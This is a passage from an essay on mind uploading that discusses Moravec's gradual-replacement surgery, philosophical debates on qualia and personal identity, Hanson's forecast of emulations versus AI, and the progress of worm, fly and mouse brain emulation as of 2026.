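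Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that recordings of this kind could ever hold enough information. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, spread among about 10²² possible connections, while a lifetime's record of what a person senses and does contains less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is about two bits per synapse, with none left to specify which neurons it joins. The philosopher of mind Chalmers (2014) is more hopeful in *Mind Uploading*. He thinks a superintelligent machine might reconstruct someone from brain scans, films, writings and friends' testimony, because the common structure of human brains rules out most possibilities. Moravec's mimic also starts from that structure. How closely it could match its owner depends on how much of a person is common structure, and neither side has a figure for that.

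Moravec's third alternative uses the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves. Surgeons had cut it to treat epilepsy and found that patients seemed almost unaffected, though careful tests showed odd effects. A patient who read the word "brush" could pick out the brush at once with the right hand but fumbled among the objects with the left. Moravec proposed to cut the bundle and connect both ends to a computer. At first the computer would only pass messages across and study them. Later it would add messages of its own, and as the brain failed with age it would take over the lost functions. He took a gentler version from Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace each ability as she loses it.

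The operation's mild side effects, which Moravec presented as an advantage, are also a reason to doubt the method. If each half of the brain can manage without the callosum and uses it mainly for coordination, most of the activity in each half never crosses it, and a computer connected there would not detect that activity. Sandberg and Bostrom, writing about interfaces in general, conclude that a person who gradually spreads into outside software has not copied a brain. They call the result a transition to a posthuman state and consider the idea too vague to judge its feasibility.

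### What gradual replacement is meant to prove

Gradual replacement challenges the common belief that a one-pass scan would kill the patient and create somebody else. Anyone who holds that belief has to say when the patient dies in the slow version. The patient is awake and talking throughout, and no single step changes more than a sliver of the brain. If no step is fatal, the patient survives them all and ends up as the same program that a scan would have produced. Moravec did not need this argument himself, because he thought the objection to the instant scan was an understandable misconception.

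The argument assumes that a piece of brain affects the rest only through the signals it takes in and sends out. Chalmers states the assumption openly. He simply supposes that the behaviour of every part of the brain can be computed, since no program could replace a part whose behaviour could not. Sandberg and Bostrom list possible complications that help show how safe this supposition is. They think it very unlikely that the brain relies on quantum computing, somewhat likely that an emulation must include chemical signals that spread through the tissue instead of crossing a single synapse, and possible that it must include the electric fields of neighbouring cells.

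Those effects are a particular problem for Moravec's surgeon, because relays and electrodes replace the missing tissue's electrical signals but do not release its chemicals. A finished emulation could simulate chemical diffusion inside the computer. Partway through the operation, however, living tissue borders a program, and the surgeon has to reproduce everything that crosses the boundary.

The button is also a weaker test than it looks. People lose neurons all the time without noticing, so a patient might feel no difference if the surgeon replaced 100 neurons with nothing. Errors too small to feel could accumulate over a billion clumps. A test lasting a few seconds also gives little evidence of whether the program will learn as the tissue would have, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that an emulation must model how synapses change with use. The surgeon's comparison of signals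 on the screen is the better check and does not require the patient to be awake.

Even if the simulated part sent perfect signals, the patient's report of "no difference" would not show whether that part felt anything. The rest of the brain produces the report, and it would produce the same one either way because it receives the same signals as before.

### Neurons and chips in philosophy

Philosophers had been arguing over that doubt since before *Mind Children*. In 1980 John Searle claimed that running the right program is not enough to make a machine understand anything, because understanding depends on the causal powers of brains. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in the same journal by imagining a person whose brain cells are replaced one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking just as before. Pylyshyn said that, on Searle's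 view, the words would at some point stop meaning anything, although nobody, including the speaker, could say when. He considered this absurd and therefore a reason to reject Searle's view. He was writing about meaning and said little about what the person would feel.

Searle took up the case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and described three possible outcomes. The chips might preserve the patient's mental life. They might preserve the mind but break its connection with behaviour, leaving a conscious patient whom the doctors take for dead. Or consciousness might shrink while behaviour stayed the same, so that a patient who was going blind would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object in front of him. Searle thought it empirically absurd that silicon could duplicate everything neurons do, but he admitted that armchair reasoning could not rule it out. He used the three cases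 to show that behaviour and consciousness can, in principle, exist without each other. Sandberg and Bostrom write in a footnote that he argued replacement would gradually remove experience, but he described this only as a possibility.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used the same replacement to argue the opposite. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Suppose a silicon copy of a brain, with the same organization down to the neuron, felt nothing. Experience would then have to vanish somewhere between the brain and the copy. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, someone halfway along would experience a dull pink while swearing that he saw bright red, and would be otherwise perfectly rational. Chalmers found it very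 implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience, so he concluded that experience stays intact throughout.

Chalmers's first argument, about fading, concerns whether the copy feels anything. His second concerns whether it feels the same things as the original, and it uses a device very like Moravec's button. Suppose that the silicon version of some brain region produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced red, and that a switch could transfer control between the two. As the switch was flipped back and forth, the person's experience would alternate between red and blue. He would notice nothing, because the organization of his brain, and therefore everything he believes and says, would stay the same. Moravec regarded the switch as a test whose result would reassure the patient. For Chalmers, the result follows from the setup, and his argument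 rests on how strange it would be for anyone to miss such a change.

Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether a patient whose brain is being replaced could go blind and know it. Searle imagined a patient who is alarmed but cannot say so. Chalmers replied that the chips preserve the organization of the whole brain, so a new thought such as "I am going blind" would have to occur apart from anything the brain was doing. This is a strong reply to Searle's example, but it does not rule out a patient who loses experience and never realizes it.

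Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks such a patient is quite possible. If a change at the back of the brain left the signals reaching the front exactly as they were, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. He therefore thinks the dancing qualia argument fails. Both sides accept that the patient's behaviour would stay the same, but they disagree about how far people can be mistaken about their own minds. Carrying out the operation would not settle the matter, because the patient's testimony is what is in dispute. Even so, Chalmers says that once people have partly uploaded friends and relatives who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious.

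Chalmers's conclusion also covers less than Moravec needed. Chalmers's copy has the same causal organization as the brain, with a separate element replacing each neuron. Moravec's surgeon models clumps of neurons or whole layers, and occasionally merges several simulations into one more efficient program. The merged program may produce the same outputs through quite different internal steps, so the claim that systems with the same organization have the same experience does not apply to it. Moravec saw no problem with such changes. He wrote that a programmer could rearrange the steps of a simulated person beyond recognition, as a clever pupil adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off, and the person would remain intact because "soul is in the mathematical equivalence".

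### Pattern identity and body identity

Even if the machine at the end of the operation is conscious, it might be someone new. Moravec contrasted two views of identity. Body identity holds that a person is the stuff of a particular body and survives only as long as that stuff continues. Moravec himself held the other view, pattern identity, in which a person is a pattern and process, and everything else is "mere jelly".

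His test case is a matter transmitter, which scans a person, removes the atoms one by one and sends a description to a receiver that builds a duplicate from local atoms. If the receiver is switched off, the traveller is certainly dead. A believer in body identity says that the traveller is dead even if the receiver is on, since the machine does the same thing to the original body either way, and that two receivers could not both produce the real traveller. Moravec answered that the pattern moves without a break from the old "jelly", his word for the body's matter, through the beam and into the new jelly, and that if there are two receivers, both travellers are the original. He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which is the same message in every printed copy of a book.

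The comparison with a message is weaker than it looks. Burning one copy does nothing to a message because a message has no experiences to lose, but whether a person would also be unharmed by the destruction of one copy is the question at issue. Moravec's definition of a person includes the process as well as the pattern, yet no mental process runs while the traveller is a beam of radio waves or a recording on tape, so the pattern alone has to preserve the person. By the same reasoning, the unbroken consciousness of the patient on the operating table is comforting, but his theory does not require it.

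The case with two receivers causes the most trouble. If both travellers are the original, then by ordinary logic they are the same person, yet within minutes one may be cold and the other warm. Moravec agreed that the copies become two people as their experiences diverge, but he thought no person would be lost if one copy were destroyed at the moment of arrival. Chalmers objects that a molecule-for-molecule twin would have his organization and his kind of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So being the same person requires more than having the same organization.

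The usual response draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that a person could survive as two people without being strictly identical to either, and that this kind of survival is what people have reason to care about. Pattern identity is easier to defend if, like Parfit's argument, it is about what is worth preserving. Moravec wanted the stronger claim of strict identity, and he dismissed the remaining fear of death as a leftover from evolution, as irrational as a fear of flying. Evolution may well explain the fear, but the fear could still be justified.

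Chalmers gives two arguments that point to opposite conclusions about whether a person survives uploading. In the first, a scan leaves the original brain unharmed, so a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist. It is natural to say that the biological one is Dave, since he keeps the house and the friends. If the digital one is not Dave while the original lives, it seems odd that killing the original would make him Dave. In the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. It is natural to say that he survives each month, and therefore all of them. Shortening the months to minutes and then to seconds seems to make no difference in principle. At the limit, the surgeons replace everything at once, and Dave should survive that too.

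The two arguments contradict each other about the case where the original brain is destroyed. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before an instant upload. He would gladly take a gradual one, which he calls certainly the safest form. He says the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages may be what transmits a person's identity. A ship whose planks are replaced over the years is arguably still the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is not.

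Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently accept the gradual method and reject the scan. They assume that both methods produce the same network of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom. They then describe an intermediate case in which billions of artificial neurons enter the brain, each pairs up with a natural one and learns its behaviour, and all of them take over together when a master switch is flipped. This case differs from a destructive scan only in where the new brain is, and from gradual replacement only in speed. They argue that neither difference could turn survival into death.

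If that is right, a person survives either both methods or neither, and someone who is sure that a scan kills can use the equivalence to reject the surgery as well. Chalmers had already identified the argument's weak point. The master switch removes the mixed stages in which old and new neurons work together, and defenders of the gradual method value those stages. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends the gradual method through immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state itself brings about its later state. On this view, a gradually replaced brain brings about its own later states, whereas a scanned brain only supplies the data for building another.

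Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers reports, 38% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives a matter transmitter, and 31% thought the traveller dies. In the survey's 2020 edition, about 54% answered that a person whose brain is replaced with a digital emulation dies, and 28% that the person survives.

### From the operating table to the microscope

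Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Roadmap set questions of identity aside and preferred scan-and-copy on engineering grounds. A living brain is very hard to scan in detail. In cats, each pulse of blood moves the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, breathing moves it by up to 950, and it stays still for only 5 to 20 milliseconds at a time. X-rays strong enough to show the detail would damage the tissue. With magnetic resonance, the main instrument in the hand of Moravec's surgeon, the random movement of water molecules blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres in living tissue. The Roadmap puts the resolution needed to trace the finest nerve fibres at about 5 nanometres, more than a thousand times finer.

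A dead brain avoids most of these problems. Technicians can freeze it or set it in resin, slice it, stain it and photograph each slice with an electron microscope for as long as necessary. The Roadmap describes a Harvard prototype that turns a block of tissue against a diamond knife, like wood on a lathe, and collects the slices on a long tape. At the speed of the microscopes of the time, imaging every part of a 10-cubic-millimetre block would have taken about 200 years. The Roadmap therefore assumes a factory of better machines. About 1,000 improved lathes could slice a human brain in three and a half years. If each point in the images were 5 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep, the slices would contain 1.1 × 10²¹ points. If only a tenth of them needed full detail, 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, reading a million points a second per beam, would finish in less than four years.

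The Roadmap treats Moravec's surgery as a form of nanodisassembly, which means taking a brain apart at a very small scale. In this case the tissue is alive and the simulation is written as the work proceeds. This leads to the paper's main argument against gradual replacement as the first method. The surgery needs a machine that can read a living brain in full detail and connect with it, at a scale of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, while operating. Anyone who had such a machine could do the easier job of taking apart a dead brain and recording what was there. The Roadmap concedes that the gradual method might become the preferred one later, if nobody found a way to scan a brain without destroying it.

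Hanson had chosen the same route in a 1994 essay, which assumed that the original brain might not survive. Moravec read a draft of the essay, but it does not mention his operation. Hanson relied instead on Merkle's 1989 report about analysing brain tissue with electron microscopes. The Roadmap calls that report the first attempt at a careful analysis of brain emulation, and Merkle and Hanson both attended the workshop behind the Roadmap. The documented influence on the method of uploading therefore runs from Merkle to both Hanson and the Roadmap. The Roadmap includes Moravec's surgery as history and as an alternative that it considers and rejects.

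### Why an economist can do without the patient

Hanson shares Moravec's assumption about local signals. He argues that the brain is finite, that physics acts locally, and that brain states survive small disturbances, so a good enough model of each small unit must exist, though it may be hard to find. His argument does not require an unbroken train of thought, because an emulated lawyer would draft the same contracts, and employers would pay the same for them, whether or not the biological lawyer survived.

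Correct behaviour is still hard to achieve. Hanson expected some of the first models to fail on details such as the hormonal control of emotion, and he thought most of them would go mad or attempt suicide. An emulation also needs some connection to the world, even if only through crude fingers and eyes.

Identity still matters to Hanson's forecast in one way, because somebody has to volunteer to be scanned. If everyone believed that a destructive scan was death, few healthy people would agree to one. But his economy needs very few volunteers, because factories can copy each emulation. He argued that emulated workers would displace others even if uploading were very expensive and hardly anyone volunteered. He suggested that many of the first people uploaded might be cryonics patients, whose bodies were frozen after death, if the law made it easier to get permission to dissect their brains.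 Unlike the patient in Moravec's procedure, a frozen patient has no train of thought to interrupt and cannot press a button. In a later talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson mentioned the questions of whether an emulation is an empty machine and whether it is "me", then moved on to the consequences.

### Gradual replacement since the Roadmap

In recent philosophy, the gradual method appears mainly in arguments about what a patient could survive, as in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. Others defend the scan directly. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira 2025), a student thesis at the California Institute of Technology, begins with a dying patient on an operating table, as Moravec did. The patient must choose between a risky transplant of the living brain and a scan that would run the mind on a supercomputer connected to a new body. The thesis argues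 that the patient would survive the scan.

A closer biological parallel to the operation is a proposal by Jean Hébert, whom the US health-research agency ARPA-H hired in 2024. He proposes to replace ageing parts of the cortex with young tissue, slowly enough for the rest of the brain to adapt and move its functions into the new tissue. This resembles the repairs in "Pigs in Cyberspace" more than the surgery in *Mind Children*, because the new tissue does not copy the cells it replaces and has to acquire its functions from the rest of the patient's brain. The result would be a younger brain that is still made of neurons and cannot run on a computer.

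## Whether robots or uploaded minds come first

Moravec and Hanson both forecast thinking machines and uploaded people, but in opposite orders. In Moravec's forecast, robots surpass people first, and people then upload themselves to avoid falling behind. He opened "Dualism Through Reductionism" by calling mind transfer a solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area. People would miss all the interesting developments, he wrote, "unless we keep up, personally and intimately, with the technologies of thought".

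Moravec's mind-transfer operation also assumes that robots come before uploads, because a society with robot surgeons able to perform it already has very capable machines. That society has little need for the patient's labour, and he uploads for his own sake. Hanson's uploads, by contrast, exist because employers want their labour.

### Hanson's case for uploads first

Hanson's 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, has a conditional title, but he thought the scenario rather likely. He began by arguing that AI is difficult because the brain is one of the most complex systems known, people may be slow to understand it, and designing an intelligence from scratch may be about as hard as understanding the brain.

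Computers as powerful as a brain could be built without that understanding, and they might exist for years before anyone could write a program of human ability to run on them. Software for a machine keeps improving long after the machine is built. In 1994, programmers could do far more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could.

In the meantime human labour would stay valuable. Computers would beat people at many tasks, and people might work surrounded by electronic helpers, but these helpers would accomplish much less without human brains. A large cut in human labour would still greatly reduce output. Most people would go on working, and most wealth would consist of their ability to work.

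Uploading requires neither the missing software nor a theory of thought, because it ports an existing mind to a new machine. An upload could do work that no other machine could, and investors could profit by funding its creation. Hanson called the day this money starts to flow the "dawn". Wages fall steeply later, when factories copy the uploads.

In Hanson's argument, ignorance about the brain holds back AI. It also keeps uploads human, because engineers who do not understand a mind cannot redesign it. He expected the upload era to end when human-level AI became affordable, or when people learned enough about the brain's large-scale organization to alter minds substantially.

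Hanson's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is hard. He based this claim on his impression from nine years of AI research and noted that many AI researchers disagreed. He also weakened it in a footnote, writing that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that dealt little with the physical world, such as an AI contract lawyer. His main example of an upload is a contract lawyer too, so the typical early job he gave uploads was one for which AI may have lacked only the software.

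### A defence that no longer needs uploads to be first

Hanson described the resulting economy at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). According to the book's website, many people think the first truly smart robots will be emulations, and cheap ones may arrive "within perhaps a century". He expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of possible futures if his key assumptions held, and to at least 5% without that condition.

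Hanson later raised the 5% to 80% in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and offered to bet at even odds. Under his new argument, emulations could arrive after capable AI, as long as there was still enough work for them to do.

He argued that a new technology replaces an old one quickly when its advantage is large and similar everywhere, and slowly when both technologies come in many varieties and serve many purposes. Asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel ones, for example, but cars have not replaced walking. Mental work and software are both enormously varied, so brains might still do some jobs long after computers had taken over most of them.

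Human brains are equally handicapped in every job because they run on tissue that hardly improves, while chips improve fast. Hanson conceded that people might therefore lose their jobs almost everywhere. Emulations would run on the same chips as rival software, so he expected them to win back many of the tasks that people had recently lost to computers. He also thought that the brain's software is unusually well integrated, whereas programmers build theirs from separate modules, which is quicker but makes the software decay sooner. On the tasks brains do best, AI might need unrealistically large investments to catch up.

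This reasoning fails if one research team finds a few key ideas and quickly builds a machine that does nearly all mental work better than anything else. Hanson called that scenario "pretty crazy", since computer science has so far advanced in modest steps. Without such a leap, he thought emulations would find plenty to do whenever they arrived, and that his book would still be relevant if they earned only 10% of the world's income.

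The weak point is "whenever", because Hanson's argument against a sudden leap does not limit how long emulation might take to arrive. If it takes long enough, many teams advancing in modest steps could also leave emulations with nothing to do.

### Could brain research produce AI first?

A common objection to Hanson's view that emulations will come first is that the knowledge needed to emulate brains would produce brain-inspired AI sooner. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation could lead instead to machines that use some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. He had favoured much the same route to AI in 1998. An emulation that can hold a job has to learn, so its builders must know how synapses change with experience. Anyone who knows that can build the same rules into an artificial network and train it without scanning a brain. Emulation also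 requires getting nearly all the details right, while an AI designer can use whichever parts help.

Hanson's comparison with porting suggests a reply. Someone who knows a programming language cannot necessarily write a great program in it, and similarly, a brain's abilities may lie mostly in an arrangement that evolution and upbringing produced. But designers may not need the whole arrangement. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) describes a model of the fly's visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues that combines partial wiring maps with ordinary machine learning. The team extended the maps to about 45,000 neurons and trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The network developed known properties of real fly neurons, although its success depended heavily on correct wiring. Designers can build such hybrids long before anyone can copy a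 complete brain.

In 1994 Hanson compared writing an intelligent program from scratch with copying a brain that nobody understands. AI's recent progress has come mostly from a third approach, training large networks on human writing. Developers of large language models borrowed little from brain scans, and they still have a poor understanding of how the trained networks work. A machine trained this way acquires many human abilities from the written record of people using them.

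Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either recall the memory or report that it was missing. Moravec's patient would care a great deal about that difference, but a firm that wants a contract drafted may not, and Hanson's forecast depends on what firms will pay for.

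Computing requirements also favour AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is what Moravec allowed for a human mind. He took a mouse's brain to be a thousandth the size of a person's, so emulation would need roughly a thousand times as much computing as an efficient program with the same abilities. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every year, the hardware for AI would arrive ten years before the hardware for emulation. That figure is rough because Moravec's estimate is rough, but for emulation to come first, as Hanson forecasts, the software for AI would have to be delayed longer than the hardware for emulation.

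### The worm, the fly and the mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, which is stricter than Hanson's. They use "simulation" for a model that only matches a brain's outputs, and they call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. The table gives their account of five species, with the human neuron count rounded to the figure Moravec used.

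| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical, using 136 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Swimming to hold position in moving water, using a simplified network |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Circuits for feeding and grooming, using about 127,400 neurons |
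| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Pieces of cortex, with most connections inferred |
| Human | About 100 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

The worm C. elegans is the strongest evidence against the porting argument. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the whole animal. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, then had a computer adjust the connections until the whole network's activity resembled that of a real worm. Part of the match therefore comes from fitting the model to the worm's activity rather than copying its nervous system.

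Experiments on living worms suggest why wiring is not enough. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Hanson's argument still holds, since those chemicals also obey local physics, but the small units he wanted to model affect one another in more ways than a wiring diagram records.

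Evidence from the fly supports Hanson better. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled the fly's brain with neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single number that is the same for the whole brain. They tuned that number on the reflex that makes a fly extend its mouthpart in response to sugar. With nothing else adjusted, the model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments in 91% of 164 cases. Roughly as Hanson predicted, a crude model of the parts, connected as in the real brain, reproduced the workings of circuits that nobody had designed.

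The success is narrow, however. The model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out electrical junctions between cells and most of the chemistry that changes a fly's state. Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 survey, so its account of his work is not independent.

Shiu is now a senior scientist at Eon Systems, a startup that in March 2026 announced a model of a fly brain controlling a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the insect stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. A co-founder called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the published brain model dated from 2024 and that Eon had not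 released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the movement came from the brain model and how much from the software that ran the body.

In September 2026, after scientists released a map of a male fly's central nervous system with about 166,000 neurons, enthusiasts posted more demonstrations, including videos of a virtual fly playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had overlearned one music track and made little use of what it saw.

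Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of those neurons by hand. The whole brain is more than 400 times larger, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. An emulation by 2028 would need either far faster mapping or a lot of guesswork about the connections, and under the stricter definition that guesswork would make it a simulation rather than an emulation.

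The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons cost more because they are larger and harder to trace than a fish's, but better tracing software is lowering the cost. Hanson's view that uploads would displace workers even if scans were very expensive may hold at $7 billion, but $10 trillion is more than any investor could raise.

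The hardest problem, which money would not solve, is working out what a neuron does from its appearance under a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge. In small animals, scientists can record activity and then map the wiring of the same individual, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal will remain extremely difficult. They propose learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, then applying that knowledge to mammals. Hanson compares brain emulation to porting software, which requires knowing the language the software is written in. Neuroscientists are still learning the brain's equivalent. By the survey's estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

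### AI in 2026 and Hanson's present view

AI is much further along, though human labour has kept its value so far. In *AI #170*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a lawyer who had found language models unusable because they made things up changed their mind after trying GPT-5.5 Pro. The same issue covers Google's claim that its AI agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Two critics, Kapoor and Narayanan, found a little truth in the claim, but the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had not released important data.

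The podcaster Robert Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence that AI progress is speeding up and found it impressive but less decisive than it first looks. Models still struggled with messy practical work, such as managing staff, suppliers and government paperwork at a real café and shop. He considers the gap between how well models do on tidy and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected US output and employment to stay close to their historical trends. They put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at 14% and thought such progress could take many people out of the workforce.

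A world in which AI does a great deal but people still earn most of the income resembles the interval Hanson described in 1994, which he expected uploads to end. AI now looks far more likely to end it, because AI already does paid work and no one has yet emulated a whole worm.

Robin Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that brain emulations will come before human-level AI built from scratch. In October 2024, the 71 people who had answered Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance.

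Hanson has not dropped the scenario. In 2026 he gave a talk called *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. He uses language models all the time and compares them to research assistants who offer decent first drafts but "can't be trusted on their own". His blog's 80% dates from before language models dominated AI, so it is a poor guide to what he would say today. But *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay that argues against him, quotes his view that a great economic transition is likely sometime "in the next few centuries", and someone with that timescale can still hope that emulation will catch up.

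### Which conclusions depend on the order

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) grouped his conclusions by what they assume. Many assume only robots, meaning machines that factories can build, that can do most jobs, and whose software can be copied. So even if AI came before uploaded minds, wages would fall to the cost of running the machines, the economy might double every month or every week, and people would live on what they owned.

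Other conclusions depend on the workers being emulations. Only emulations would remember being human, fall in love, argue and gossip, and only they would be copied from particular people, whom firms would choose for intelligence and conscientiousness. Hanson suggested that copies of perhaps 300 individuals might make up most of the population, so that a worker could walk into a meeting and already know the character of everyone there. These predictions apply what social scientists know about people to an unfamiliar economy, and that knowledge is much less useful for predicting the behavior of software that was never a person.

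In 1994 Robin Hanson advised readers preparing for uploads to own a wide range of assets rather than rely on wages, and he noted that the same strategy would suit a world in which AI came first. He also thought emulations would be unlikely to revolt if they lived and traded among ordinary people, just as short people do not rise up against tall ones, and he extended this argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. That extension is less certain, because the argument relies on friendships and shared institutions, which emulations would bring from their human lives but new machines would have to acquire.

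Who would pay for uploading also depends on which comes first. If AI can do nearly every job more cheaply, no investor will fund a scan to use the upload as a worker. The remaining customers would be people who want to be uploaded, for the reason Moravec gave. AI may also make uploading possible. The first people to trace neurons in images of a whole fly brain needed 11.2 hours per neuron, while a later team that used AI for most of the tracing needed 19 minutes.

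## Copying, backing up and speeding up a mind

People who upload become programs, whether they do it for Moravec's reasons or an employer's. A computer can copy a program, back it up and speed it up, none of which a surgeon can do with a brain. Moravec and Hanson started from nearly the same list of these abilities, but Moravec asked how they would benefit the person who had them, while Hanson asked how they would affect the price of labour.

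### What a mind can do as a program

In Moravec's scenario, the patient wakes up in a machine with a control marked "speed". The surgeon had set it to slow so that the simulation kept time with the remaining brain tissue. The patient turns it to fast and thinks a thousand times faster. A month would then feel like about 83 years, which Moravec rounded up to a century. A cup dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor, which would feel like seven and a half minutes. Moravec imagined someone using that time to consider whether to catch it, and perhaps to solve the equations of its motion. In an awkward social situation, the same person could read a book on etiquette before answering.

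Moravec doubted that an unaltered mind could stand so much time. Boredom stops people from wasting effort, but it also limits how long they can work on one problem. Soon after the transfer, the owner would therefore change the program so that boredom set in much later than it does for even the most dogged scholar today. Thoughts would then branch into many layers of sidetracks, and the owner would need a larger short-term memory to follow them. Long-term memory would also have to grow, to hold a lifetime of events every month.

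The owner can also copy the program into a second machine, which gives two versions of the same person, both thinking and feeling. A copy on magnetic tape serves as a backup. If an accident destroys the machine, reading the tape into a blank computer restores the person, without the experiences since the recording. Moravec thought permanent death would be very unlikely with enough copies in enough places.

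A program can travel as a signal, for instance on a laser beam between planets. In Moravec's example, a traveller who hears of life on a neutron star builds a robot there out of neutron matter and transmits his mind to it. Nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones, so he might live through a year there in half a minute and then send his mind home. Moravec had the return message arrive "perhaps a minute later", which leaves out the travel time. The nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light years away, so the sleeping original would wake many centuries later with one year of new memories.

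Moravec thought a program could merge the memories of copies that had lived apart, labelling each memory with the body it happened in. Two different people could merge their memories too. By exchanging only selected memories, they could share a skill or an attitude far better than by talking. He expected people to do this more and more, because no mind could hold all of civilization's knowledge and somebody else would usually have a better version of any given skill. People would keep replacing their own memories with other people's until most of what anyone remembered had happened to somebody else. In "Dualism Through Reductionism", Moravec predicted that "larger, communal egos" would replace the individual. He compared the process to sexual reproduction, which breaks up each generation's combinations of genes and makes new ones. He thought death would lose its poignancy, because for a while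 others could still reassemble a person who had dissolved into the common pool.

Moravec thought the same methods would work on any animal with a large brain, including dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid, and he hoped to bring their thoughts and skills into human culture. He put the largest of these brains at up to twenty times the size of a human one, but the heaviest known brain, the sperm whale's, weighs only about six times as much as a person's. The simplest organisms might contribute little more than their DNA. Moravec argued that databanks spread through space would keep this knowledge safer than living species do, since genes and ideas are often lost when the conditions that produced them change.

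### How much dies with a copy

Moravec concluded from pattern identity that the harm of losing a copy depends on how long it has been running on its own. As with the matter transmitter's two travellers, destroying one copy at the instant of its creation kills nobody, because everything that person might have done or thought is still open to the other. After a short while the copies differ a little, and destroying one loses a little. After a year, killing one is murdering "a unique human being". Moravec set no date at which a copy becomes someone new, and compared the question to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

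Moravec applied the same reasoning to backups. If someone dies in an accident today, a tape made last week contains a slightly different person, and only the week since then is lost. He thought knowing this could comfort someone in danger.

Speeding up copies of a mind greatly shortens the period in which destroying one would matter little. Two copies running a thousand times faster than people would each live through a year in under nine hours. Copies made at breakfast would be separate people by evening, and by Moravec's standard destroying one would be murder.

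The rule also gives no way to add up small losses. If a million copies each run for an hour and then stop, they lose a million hours, or about 114 years, but by Moravec's reasoning each loss is slight. He had little reason to consider such a case, because people in his account copy themselves for safety or adventure, and nobody makes copies by the million.

### The same abilities with a price attached

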